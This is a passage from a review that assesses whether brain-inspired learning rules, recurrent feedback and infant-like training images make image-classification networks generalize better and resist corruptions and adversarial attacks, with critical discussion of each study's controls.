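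### Worse generalization in recurrent networks

Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond accuracy: generalization properties of bio-plausible temporal credit assignment rules*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied recurrent networks, in which a weight affects the output at many later moments. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, stores the whole history of activity and sends the error back through it. Brains do not appear to keep such a record, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning in biological and artificial networks. Biologically plausible alternatives therefore leave out some of the ways past activity influences the error. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues tested three of these truncated rules, holding the architecture, data and objective constant.

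The truncated rules had larger generalization gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy) than backpropagation through time on all three tasks: classifying digits presented as a sequence, generating a pattern, and judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay match. Their gaps also varied more between training runs.

They trace this to the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ the curvature. New data shift the minimum slightly. If it moves by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 20 and by 1 when $\lambda$ is 200. A network at a flat minimum should therefore do better on new data than one at a sharp minimum.

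Gradient descent can't settle at very sharp minima. The gradient at distance $d$ is $\lambda d$, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$d' = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,d,$$

which shrinks in size only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the network overshoots any minimum with curvature above 20 and moves on until it finds a flatter one. Now write the update direction of an approximate rule as

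$$\hat g = \rho\, g + e,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $e$ is an error at right angles to it. If $e$ doesn't point along the sharpest directions, the condition becomes $\lambda < 2/(\rho\eta)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the network can settle at minima with a curvature of up to 200. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound with a different constant but the same dependence on $\rho$ for a simple recurrent network, and measured values of $\rho$ between about 0.02 and 0.3.

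Raising the learning rate as a remedy also enlarges $e$. When they scaled up a truncated rule to match the progress of the true gradient, the numbers in the network quickly overflowed. Starting with a high learning rate and gradually lowering it may help, and they suggest that the brain could adjust its learning rate this way.

In their most informative control, they trained networks with the exact gradient but multiplied each update by $\rho$. Curvature behaved much as it did under the truncated rule, and generalization also worsened. The harm therefore seems to come from small effective steps rather than from anything specifically biological. The evidence that curvature causes the harm is weaker, because curvature correlated only loosely with the generalization gap, and a bound on curvature permits sharp minima without requiring them.

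### How both results can be true

Song and colleagues' rule, prospective configuration, departs from backpropagation by working out how changes in one layer will affect the others and compensating for them, whereas the truncated rules depart from it by losing information about the past. In the bear's network, $\rho$ for predictive coding is 0.39, and the part of the update at right angles to the gradient is less than half as long as the part along it. Tripling the learning rate restores the lost progress with little harm, and the sideways part helps by preserving the network's prediction of the smell. Agreement with the gradient is therefore a poor measure of a learning rule on its own, and a better test is whether the rule can take large enough steps and what the part of each step that doesn't follow the gradient does.

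The studies also measured different things. Song and colleagues mostly measured how quickly test error fell in networks that process each image separately, while Liu, Ghosh and colleagues measured the generalization gap at the end of training on tasks that unfold over time. A direct comparison would train the same recurrent networks with predictive coding, a truncated rule and backpropagation through time, tune the learning rate for each, and record the final gap and the curvature of the loss. Researchers have already extended predictive coding to recurrent networks. Both groups used test data that resembled their training data, so the comparison would also need to test altered inputs to show whether either finding bears on robustness.

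### The scale reached by 2026

Until recently, local rules worked only on small problems. Kerjan and colleagues have now trained a ten-layer predictive-coding network on full-size ImageNet with equilibrium propagation. The table compares its errors with those of the same network trained by backpropagation, and with the best earlier results they list for each method.

| Training | Dataset | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
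|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, earlier best | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7% | 20.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation, earlier best | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | Full-size ImageNet | 33.8% | 13.2% |
| Backpropagation | Full-size ImageNet | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Inoue and colleagues report that a faster implementation called FastHebb has made it possible to use Hebbian learning on ImageNet and in deep networks. Models with more realistic neurons remain far behind. Kendall trained a network of simulated neurons that can produce electrical spikes, and reports an error of 2.8% on MNIST.

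The ImageNet result used weak nudging, the version closest to backpropagation and so the least likely to produce a different kind of network. On the small ImageNet images, nudging did much better than partly fixing the outputs at the correct answer, which is closer to Song and colleagues' approach. Some of that advantage came from a better measure of error. The rules that might generalize differently are thus not yet the ones that scale best. Kerjan and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean images, but their two ImageNet networks would be easy to test with adversarial attacks. Both act as ordinary feedforward networks once trained, so AutoAttack could use their exact gradients. Any large difference in robustness would be surprising.

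## Recurrent and top-down processing

Once trained, Kerjan and colleagues' predictive-coding networks classify each image in a single pass from input to output, unlike the visual cortex. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, each feedforward connection in the visual cortex has one or more counterparts that are not feedforward, and signals keep travelling along these while an animal looks at a picture. A network with such connections could use its initial response to an image to correct itself. Some of these networks also use predictive coding, but they use it to adjust their activity while their weights stay fixed, rather than to learn.

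### Lateral, top-down and generative connections

Lateral recurrence links units within one layer. For example, a unit that detects part of an edge can strengthen a neighbour that detects the next part. Top-down feedback runs from a later layer to an earlier one, and it can bring in information that the image does not contain. The review *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that attention needs top-down connections to affect vision because the brain represents current goals outside the visual cortex. Expectations need top-down connections for the same reason.

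Generative feedback is top-down feedback used to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, or the image itself. Subtracting the reconstruction from the real activity gives a prediction error, which the network can use to revise its activity. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports that activity in the brain's object-recognition pathway is consistent with these error signals.

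### Images that monkeys recognise late

Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for signs that object recognition needs recurrence. They showed 88 people and two monkeys 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, each for 100 milliseconds, then asked which of two objects had appeared. AlexNet did the same task. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well on 149 "control" images.

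Kar and colleagues then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. They trained a classifier to identify the object from the neurons' activity in each 10-millisecond window, and noted when it became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that feedback can reach the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds. The 30-millisecond delay therefore leaves time for signals to go back and forth.

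Slower input does not explain the delay, because IT neurons began to respond to both sets of images at the same time. Differences in contrast and similar properties explain little of it, since a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after Kar and colleagues equalised them. The delay also appeared when the monkeys only looked at the images. Kar and colleagues also showed a scrambled pattern after each image, which should cut recurrent processing short. The pattern impaired recognition of challenge images more than recognition of control images when the images were shown for 167 milliseconds or less, but not when they were shown for 267 milliseconds.

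These results make a strong case that extra processing helps with difficult images. The evidence that recurrent connections do this processing is less direct, because Kar and colleagues did not block those connections. The images included cluttered backgrounds, occluded objects and missing parts, but no adversarial perturbations. Adversarial perturbations sway people who see them only briefly, perhaps because recurrence has too little time to correct them. But perturbations made with an adversarially trained network had about as much effect after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 100.

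### Depth, parameters and computation

AlexNet's responses predicted 44% of the explainable variation in inferior temporal (IT) cortex activity 90 to 110 milliseconds after an image appeared, but less than 20% at later times. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late activity better, and so did CORnet, a shallower network with recurrent connections. The deeper networks also failed on fewer images. Kar and colleagues concluded that extra layers and recurrence can serve a similar function.

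A recurrent network may be more robust than a feedforward one simply because it is effectively deeper. Unrolling a recurrent network means writing out its time steps as successive layers. The result is a long feedforward network that differs from an ordinary one only in that its layers share weights.

A convincing test of a recurrent network needs two feedforward controls, one with the same number of weights and one with the same depth and computation. Suppose a recurrent network with ten layers and a million weights processes each image five times. Unrolled, it has 50 layers and does five times the computation of a single pass, still with a million weights. A ten-layer feedforward network matches its number of weights but not its depth or computation. A 50-layer feedforward network with layers of the same size matches its depth and computation but has five million weights.

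A white-box attack on a recurrent network should backpropagate through every unrolled time step. Otherwise, its gradient won't account for the corrections that feedback makes.

### A predictive-coding network over two time steps

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, studied networks in which layer $i$ updates its activity $m_i$ by

$$m_i(t+1) = \mu\, m_i(t) + \gamma\, F_i\big(m_{i-1}(t+1)\big) + \beta\, B_{i+1}\big(m_{i+1}(t)\big) - \alpha \nabla \epsilon_i(t).$$

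The first term is a memory of the layer's previous activity. In the second, $F_i$ computes the usual feedforward signal from the layer below, and in the third, $B_{i+1}$ computes the prediction from the layer above. The weights $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ add up to 1.

The last term corrects errors in layer $i$'s prediction of the layer below, $B_i(m_i)$. The error $\epsilon_i$ is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the actual activity of the layer below. Subtracting the gradient of $\epsilon_i$ with respect to $m_i$ moves layer $i$'s activity towards values that would predict the layer below more accurately.

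An example network receives two neighbouring pixels of a bar, which are always equally bright in its training images. Two middle units copy the pixels, and a top unit averages the middle units and predicts that both will equal this average. The network now receives a bar with a speck of dirt on it, so the pixels are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and 1. Let $\mu = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

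On the first pass, the middle units copy the pixels, and the top unit's activity is 0.5. It predicts 0.5 for both middle units. There is no error to correct yet, because the middle units match the pixels exactly. At the first time step, the middle units therefore become

$$0.2\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0.5, 0.5) = (0.75,\ 0.25).$$

The top unit still has an activity of 0.5 and makes the same prediction, but the middle units no longer match the pixels. One is 0.25 too low and the other is 0.25 too high, so at the second time step the error term adds 0.05 to the low one and subtracts 0.05 from the high one.

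| | First middle unit | Second middle unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| First time step | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second time step, without the error term | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Second time step, with the error term | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If a later stage reports a broken bar whenever the gap is above 0.6, one step of feedback corrects its answer. The error term works against this correction because it pulls the units back towards the pixels, including the dirt. If the bar really were broken, the same prediction would hide the break.

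### Feedback under noise

Alamia and colleagues first tested a small network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 images. They trained the feedforward weights to classify clean images and the feedback weights to reconstruct each layer from the one above. They then froze the weights and optimized $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each type and level of noise. The optimized values gave feedback and error correction more influence as noise increased. Removing the feedback lowered accuracy at high noise levels. The network was also more robust to noise when its feedback weights were trained for reconstruction than when they were trained for classification.

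This small network outperformed four feedforward networks on noisy images. One had the same forward architecture, and the other three, which had larger filters, more features or more layers, were good controls for size. But all four processed each image only once, so they did not control for the small network's repeated computation.

For larger networks, the group used Predify, its software package for adding predictive-coding feedback to trained networks. With one set of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ throughout, feedback improved a ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images only marginally. With separate values for each of the network's five blocks of layers, accuracy improved by about 6% at the highest corruption severity. For EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, the gain was more than 20% under the strongest Gaussian noise and more than 15% when random pixels turned black or white. The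 optimizer gave feedback the most weight in the early layers.

But Alamia and colleagues chose these values using images with the same type and level of noise as in the test, while the feedforward networks were trained only on clean images. The optimizer set only 15 values for ResNet18 and 24 for EfficientNet-B0, which limits how much the networks could learn about the noise. Still, a fair control would tune as many settings in a feedforward network, such as the strength of each block's output, on the same noisy images. In practice, a network would also have to estimate how noisy an image is.

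### Feedback under attack

Feedback may help less against an adversary than against noise. Random noise often leaves the later layers' representation of the image roughly correct, so their predictions can correct activity in the early layers. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to distort that later representation, and if it succeeds, the feedback may fill in features of the wrong class.

Alamia and colleagues unrolled their small network over ten time steps, attacked it with PGD and a similar method, and measured the median perturbation needed to fool it. Fooling networks with strong top-down feedback took larger perturbations than fooling the feedforward network. Error correction without feedback gave no benefit, and adding it to a network with feedback slightly reduced robustness. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the error signal emphasises the perturbation, as it emphasised the dirt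 on the bar.

They also unrolled the feedforward network over ten steps to keep the depths equal. But with $\gamma = 1$ and the other terms at zero, every step repeats the same calculation, so unrolling added no useful depth. They report no black-box attacks, and no attacks of any kind on the larger networks, so some of the apparent gain could come from gradient masking.

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, tested a more elaborate design, CNN-F. After a first pass, CNN-F takes its provisional answer and a record of which units were active, and runs the computation backwards to generate the early features it would expect. It then moves the real features $h$ part of the way towards the generated ones $g$,

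$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t),$$

and classifies the result again. Its units also change their response according to the sign of the feedback.

On the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, CNN-F resisted PGD better than the same network without feedback when neither had adversarial training. Huang and colleagues then combined CNN-F with adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST the gain was small, with the lowest accuracy under any attack rising from 77.1% to between 78.3% and 79.6%. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, they obtained the following accuracies, taking CNN-F's answer either from its last iteration or from the average of all its iterations.

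| Attack | CNN | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD through all iterations | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA through all iterations | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |

CNN-F's lowest accuracy is more than six percentage points above the ordinary network's. But PGD through all iterations did less damage than an attack on the first pass, although it should do more because the first-pass attack ignores the feedback. In one version of CNN-F, accuracy was 45.6% under the first-pass attack and 67.4% under the full one, so the full attack missed many perturbations that the simpler one found. Huang and colleagues give two reasons: the unrolled network is deeper, and they had to approximate the gradient for some units that have no usable one.

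Results with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, cast further doubt on the six-point gain. Against the ordinary network, PGD lowered accuracy 24 points more than SPSA did, which shows how much a true gradient helps. Against the last iteration of CNN-F, PGD through all iterations lowered accuracy only two points more than SPSA, which suggests that PGD's gradient was poor. SPSA through all iterations also lowered accuracy 8 to 15 points more for CNN-F than for the ordinary network. Six points is therefore an upper bound on the gain, and a better approximation of the gradient might remove it.

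The comparison also doesn't show what causes any real gain. Huang and colleagues compared CNN-F with the same network run once, not with a deeper or wider one. During adversarial training, CNN-F also learned to regenerate the clean image's features from the perturbed image, a training signal that the ordinary network did not receive.

### Feedback that matters mainly in training

In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) added three feedback loops between neighbouring stages of a VGG16 network, along with lateral connections, and fine-tuned the network on ImageNet. They tested it with the loops running for four steps and with the loops switched off, which leaves an ordinary feedforward network of the original size.

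| Test | Original VGG16 | Trained with loops, loops off | Trained with loops, loops on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet images | 71.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 13.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| FGSM attack | 42.5% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Partly hidden vehicles | 34.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

About 96% of the gain on noisy images and on hidden vehicles remains without the loops, so that part can't come from recurrent correction at test time, extra depth or extra parameters. Yan and colleagues propose that feedback during training guides the feedforward weights towards more distinct features. They don't report results for a VGG16 fine-tuned for the same length of time without loops, so the additional training may explain some or all of the improvement.

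Feedback at test time mattered more in a version without lateral connections. Under the same strong noise, its accuracy was 11.3% with feedback off and 16.1% with it on. Some of this difference may arise because the weights had adapted to feedback, but 16.1% is still three percentage points above the original VGG16. A version with only lateral connections reached 15.1% with them off and 16.0% with them on.

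The attack result deserves little weight, because the FGSM attack was so weak that even the original VGG16 kept 42.5% accuracy. The large improvement on occluded vehicles is more interesting and fits the biological evidence better, because occlusion is one of the conditions thought to require more than a single feedforward pass (*Beyond core object recognition*).

### More iterations and longer memory

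*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested recurrence on moving images. The networks had to judge whether an approaching object would hit the observer, while attacks altered the object's surface texture. One network, RAFT, estimates the motion between two video frames and can refine its estimate over 1, 6 or 12 iterations, so an experimenter can increase computation without adding parameters.

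RAFT was clearly more robust to PGD with twelve iterations than with six, but no more robust to a black-box attack or to perturbations made for other networks. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, since each iteration lengthens the chain the gradient must pass through. The black-box attacks may also have been too weak to reveal a real difference. Garcia-Duran and colleagues call repeated refinement a possible source of robustness to white-box attacks only. Extra iterations had little or no consistent effect in a version of RAFT with coarser, fly-like input and different training.

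Results on ordinary distortions were mixed. RAFT with twelve iterations was most robust to noise on the video frames and flicker, and least robust to fog and jerky motion. Networks that carry activity from frame to frame did well against flicker, jerky motion and frame noise, probably because memory averages out brief changes. A feedforward network also became more robust to all the tested distortions when it received five or ten frames at once instead of two, so this benefit does not require recurrence.

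Biological wiring gave no additional protection. One of the recurrent networks, FlyNet, takes its connections from a map of the fruit fly's visual system. Two similar networks without that detailed wiring were more robust than FlyNet under every adversarial attack. One of them had the same number of connections as FlyNet. However, it also had far more trainable parameters, and Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each design.

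FlyNet also shares a known weakness of real flies. When a moving pattern switches between dark and light from one frame to the next, flies and people see it move backwards. The same switching made FlyNet miss approaching objects. Adversarial textures disrupted the same comparison between neighbouring points that flies use to detect motion. Textures designed only to reverse that comparison, without access to the network, reduced FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3.

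## Shape bias, human-like errors and infant-like training images

Copying a fly's wiring did not make FlyNet more robust, but a network can also be made to resemble an animal through its training images. Young infants see the world as blurred, pale and low in contrast. Several groups have trained networks on images degraded in these ways, hoping that the networks will learn to recognise objects by shape, as people do, and that this will make them robust.

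### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, using 1,280 cue-conflict images like the cat with an elephant's skin described in the first section. To make these images, they combined only pictures that all four of their test networks had already classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback in the brain.

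People almost always chose the shape over the texture, with a shape bias of 0.96. The networks scored 0.43 (AlexNet), 0.31 (GoogLeNet), 0.22 (ResNet-50) and 0.17 (VGG-16).

One reason is that a network can do well on ImageNet with little use of shape. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which can't relate distant parts of an object, still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on the repainted images, the patch network reached a top-five accuracy of only 10% on them, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79%.

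Training on the repainted images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81. Although the network hadn't trained on any of the distortions tested, it resisted most of them better than the ordinary network did, with blur an exception. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones brought it back to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to recognising objects by shape.

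The test has weaknesses besides the one described in the first section, where a network raised its shape bias just by getting worse at recognising textures. Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks found many of the images hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that many of the images convey neither shape nor texture clearly, and that networks can have similar ratios even when they differ greatly in how well they use each cue. A high shape bias is therefore more convincing when another test of shape recognition supports it.

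### Training on an infant's view

The developmental visual diet, a training method introduced in 2025, changes a network's training images as the network's simulated age increases. Its developers fitted curves to measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25, then used them to degrade each image to match the simulated age. In the main version, each pass through the training set represents two months of age, so the network reaches 25 after 150 passes.

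To imitate poor acuity, the method blurs the image. For an image $w$ pixels wide and an acuity of $v$, where normal 20/20 vision is 1, the width of the blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600)\, w}{100\, v}.$$

For a 224-pixel image, this gives about 9 pixels for very poor (20/600) vision and 0.3 pixels for normal vision. To imitate weak colour vision, the method mixes the image with a grey copy and increases the share of colour with age.

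The contrast step first splits the image into striped patterns of different widths and directions. It then deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}.$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, $t$ is the age in months, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The main version uses $\beta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 150$. When $C_t$ is 0, any pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum power disappears.

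Losing contrast is different from losing sharpness. Suppose an animal's outline produces a fine pattern with a thousandth of the maximum power, and its fur produces an equally fine pattern with a hundred-thousandth of the maximum. Strong blur removes both, but the contrast threshold removes only the fur. The outline stays in the image, so learning it can still help the network.

The developers trained ResNet-50 networks with different parts of the diet and measured their shape bias:

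| Training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 |
| Developing acuity alone | 0.41 |
| Developing contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| Full diet | 0.85 |

Earlier work on infant-like training had mostly stressed blur, but blur contributed little in this study. The developers trained only one network on each partial set of degradations, so small differences would mean little, but the gap between the results for acuity and contrast sensitivity is large. Shape bias was also lower when a network saw the same degraded images in random order instead of developmental order.

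Only part of the method is based on measurements of human eyesight. The developers tried 48 combinations of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the number of months per pass on a small dataset, and compared the resulting accuracy and shape bias. The high shape bias is therefore partly due to tuning, but the chosen settings also raised shape bias on larger datasets and in other kinds of network without further tuning.

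### How robust the diet makes a network

The developers tested the networks on 16 kinds of distortion. At high severity, the full diet roughly doubled accuracy under noise, blur and weather effects, and raised it three- to fourfold under distortions such as pixelation and compression. As blur increased, the network's accuracy declined at about the same rate as people's.

The diet also helped against white-box attacks, raising accuracy at the strongest setting from 17% to 40% under FGSM and from 11% to 39% under PGD. As with neural regularization, the trained model is an ordinary network, so there is no obvious cause of gradient masking.

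But the strongest setting was a limit of only 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one of the 255 pixel levels. That is almost exactly the smallest limit in the tests of V1 front ends, where VOneResNet50 gained 39 points over an ordinary ResNet50. The diet's gain was smaller, at 28 points, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the networks learned from different images. The front end's advantage almost vanished at 4/255, and a result at 0.001 gives no reason to expect the diet to do better at that larger limit.

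The developers also compared the diet with adversarial training, which took 4.6 times as long. The adversarially trained networks did well against FGSM and a related attack, but worse than the diet-trained networks against what the developers call black-box attacks. These attacks add random noise rather than search for a harmful perturbation, so this comparison measures accuracy on corrupted images. The result fits the pattern for other brain-like components, which tend to compete with adversarial training on corruptions but not on strong attacks.

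*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the benefit on corruptions. The researchers trained networks on unlabelled videos of objects, with colour and sharpness improving over simulated infancy and the scene changing smoothly over time. Each of these changes improved robustness to corruptions, as did all of them together. Their method doesn't include contrast sensitivity, so the two studies don't support the same single ingredient.

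### Separating shape bias from varied training images

Training on repainted photographs or infant-like images raises both shape bias and robustness, but the shape bias may not cause the robustness. Repainting also shows the network each kind of object in many colours and textures, and this variety could make it robust even if it doesn't rely on shape.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps. An edge map is a black-and-white drawing of an object's contours, so it preserves shape and removes texture but doesn't vary the style. The researchers trained ResNet18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, starting with one kind of image and then adding ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

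The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy over 15 corruptions. The shape bias follows from the counts.

| First training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
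| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost three percentage points. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. Every network trained on repainted images was more robust than the two that were not, so Mummadi and colleagues attribute the robustness to varied style and call shape bias a by-product.

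They rank the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs, because it gave more shape answers and because it lost more accuracy when they cut up images and shuffled the pieces. The usual ratio reverses this ranking. Their conclusion doesn't depend on which measure is used, since accuracy on corrupted images follows neither ranking.

Another of their experiments helps to explain why varied images work. They took the network trained on ordinary photographs and used blurred images to retrain only the settings that rescale and shift its units' activity. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, though the filters had not changed. The network had already learned features that survive blur but had given them little weight. This isn't a fair defence, because the network was retrained on the same kind of blur as in the test, but it suggests that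 varied training may mainly change how much weight a network gives each of its features.

These results show that a high shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust to corruptions, but they don't rule out that some kinds of shape information help. Edge maps consist of thin lines, which noise and blur can easily disrupt, whereas infant-like training images emphasise large structures with strong contrast.

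### Shape bias across many networks

If shape bias generally made networks robust, it should predict robustness across many training methods. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this with 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Architecture affects both shape bias and robustness, and many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once it was held fixed.

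The only regular pattern they found for shape bias was that networks with more of it were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Shape bias didn't reliably predict corruption accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias were somewhat better at recognising sketches, paintings and other renderings, which is unsurprising because these images lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained networks, robustness to PGD peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5.

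Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well each network recognised images that contained only coarse or only fine detail. Networks that relied more on coarse detail tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks, as was also true of the networks trained on mouse recordings, but across all 48 networks this reliance had no meaningful relation to the other kinds of generalization. Networks with some ability to use fine detail that people can barely see tended to perform better on everything except adversarial attacks.

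These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks were very similar apart from the attacks used in training. Shape bias could still help in combination with something else, but the results give little reason to increase it on its own.

### A narrower band of detail

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) looked for a more basic difference between people and networks. They asked 14 people and 76 networks to identify objects in grey, low-contrast photographs with added noise. Each noise pattern covered a single octave of spatial frequency, so its finest stripes were half as wide as its coarsest. For each of seven octaves, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. The frequencies where noise reduces accuracy most form the observer's channel, the band of detail that recognition depends on.

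The human channel was one octave wide, the same width that earlier studies had found for letters and simple stripes. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. For a channel centred on 28 stripe cycles per image, one octave runs from about 20 to 40 cycles, while four octaves run from 7 to 112. Noise at 10 or 80 cycles would therefore disturb a network with the four-octave channel but hardly affect a person.

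Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and the channel's width, centre and noise sensitivity together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. But in their results, networks with stronger adversarial training were more robust to PGD and had wider channels that were less like the human one.

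Their PGD attack allowed changes of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels, which is enough to defeat nearly any conventionally trained network. The test therefore couldn't show whether channel width affects how robust those networks are to smaller changes. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the channel measurements on their 48 networks with more images and all 1,000 classes. Networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on clean and corrupted images, while those with wider channels tended to be more adversarially robust, though there were many exceptions. A human-like channel may thus help with ordinary distortions, but neither study tested this by narrowing a network's channel directly.

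### Whether networks make the same mistakes as people

A network can prefer shapes and match people's accuracy but still fail on different images, so error consistency needs separate evidence.

In 2021, Robert Geirhos and others published what Subramanian and colleagues call the largest comparison of people and networks on object recognition. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the distorted image sets, where people saw each image only briefly. But the networks' errors still differed substantially from people's. Networks trained in very different ways were more similar to one another than to people in which images they found hard. Training on much larger datasets often brought a network's errors closer to human ones. The gap in robustness thus narrowed faster than the gap in errors, and the most effective change was more data, which isn't a biological component.

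*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compares people with vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them in words, on six tests of reading charts and graphs. It reports that each model's errors correlated far less with people's errors than the errors of two groups of people correlated with each other. Charts require reading and reasoning as well as vision, so this result is weak evidence about object recognition.

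*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) classifies the mistakes that models make when they describe photographs. Older models often missed or misidentified objects in the harder of two image sets, while newer ones detected nearly all the objects and gave descriptions similar to people's. This improved accuracy doesn't show that the remaining mistakes are human-like. Measuring error consistency between people and current models would require images so difficult that both often fail.

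### What infant-like training adds to scale

Larger and more varied training sets can also raise shape bias. Most of Subramanian and colleagues' networks had a shape bias of 0.1 to 0.2, but vision transformers and convolutional networks trained on much larger datasets scored higher. Gavrikov and Keuper cite other work showing the same trend, including in a transformer with 22 billion parameters. But they also found that a ResNet-50 that had learned from 100 million additional images without labels had the same shape bias as the ordinary one, 0.21, so the way a network learns matters too.

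The clearest advantage of the infant diet is that it needs no extra images. Its developers used at most 1.5 million images, and the diet also raised shape bias in networks trained on only 280,000. This fits one of the reasons for studying infants, which is that children of four or five can outperform very capable vision models at recognising objects in difficult images. The method could be useful for applications such as medical imaging, where training images may be scarce, even if scale achieves the same result elsewhere.

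Repainting existing photographs also requires no new ones, and it raised shape bias to 0.81 without drawing on biology. The infant diet appears to have an advantage on a different test, in which large shapes such as a cat or a guitar are hidden in the layout of a natural scene. In tests by the diet's developers, networks trained on repainted images recognised few of these shapes despite their high shape bias, while networks trained on the diet recognised many more. The diet-trained networks also beat three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. But those models had to choose one of 1,000 ImageNet labels for each image, which is an unusual task for them, and newer models have since replaced them.

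It is less certain that the benefit comes from imitating development. The contrast step is simple image processing that an engineer could use without knowing anything about infants. The best evidence that the developmental order contributes is that shape bias was lower when the images were shuffled. A stronger test would compare the diet with a fixed contrast threshold, repainted photographs and PRIME, using the same training images and networks with equal clean accuracy. It should measure accuracy both on corrupted images and under PGD at 4/255, because the original attacks on diet-trained networks used only far smaller perturbations.

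## Whether brain similarity and robustness go together across models

Experiments with front ends, recordings and training images change one network at a time. Researchers can also compare many finished networks and check whether the more brain-like ones are harder to fool. Dapello and colleagues did this before they built VOneNet.

### The correlation with V1

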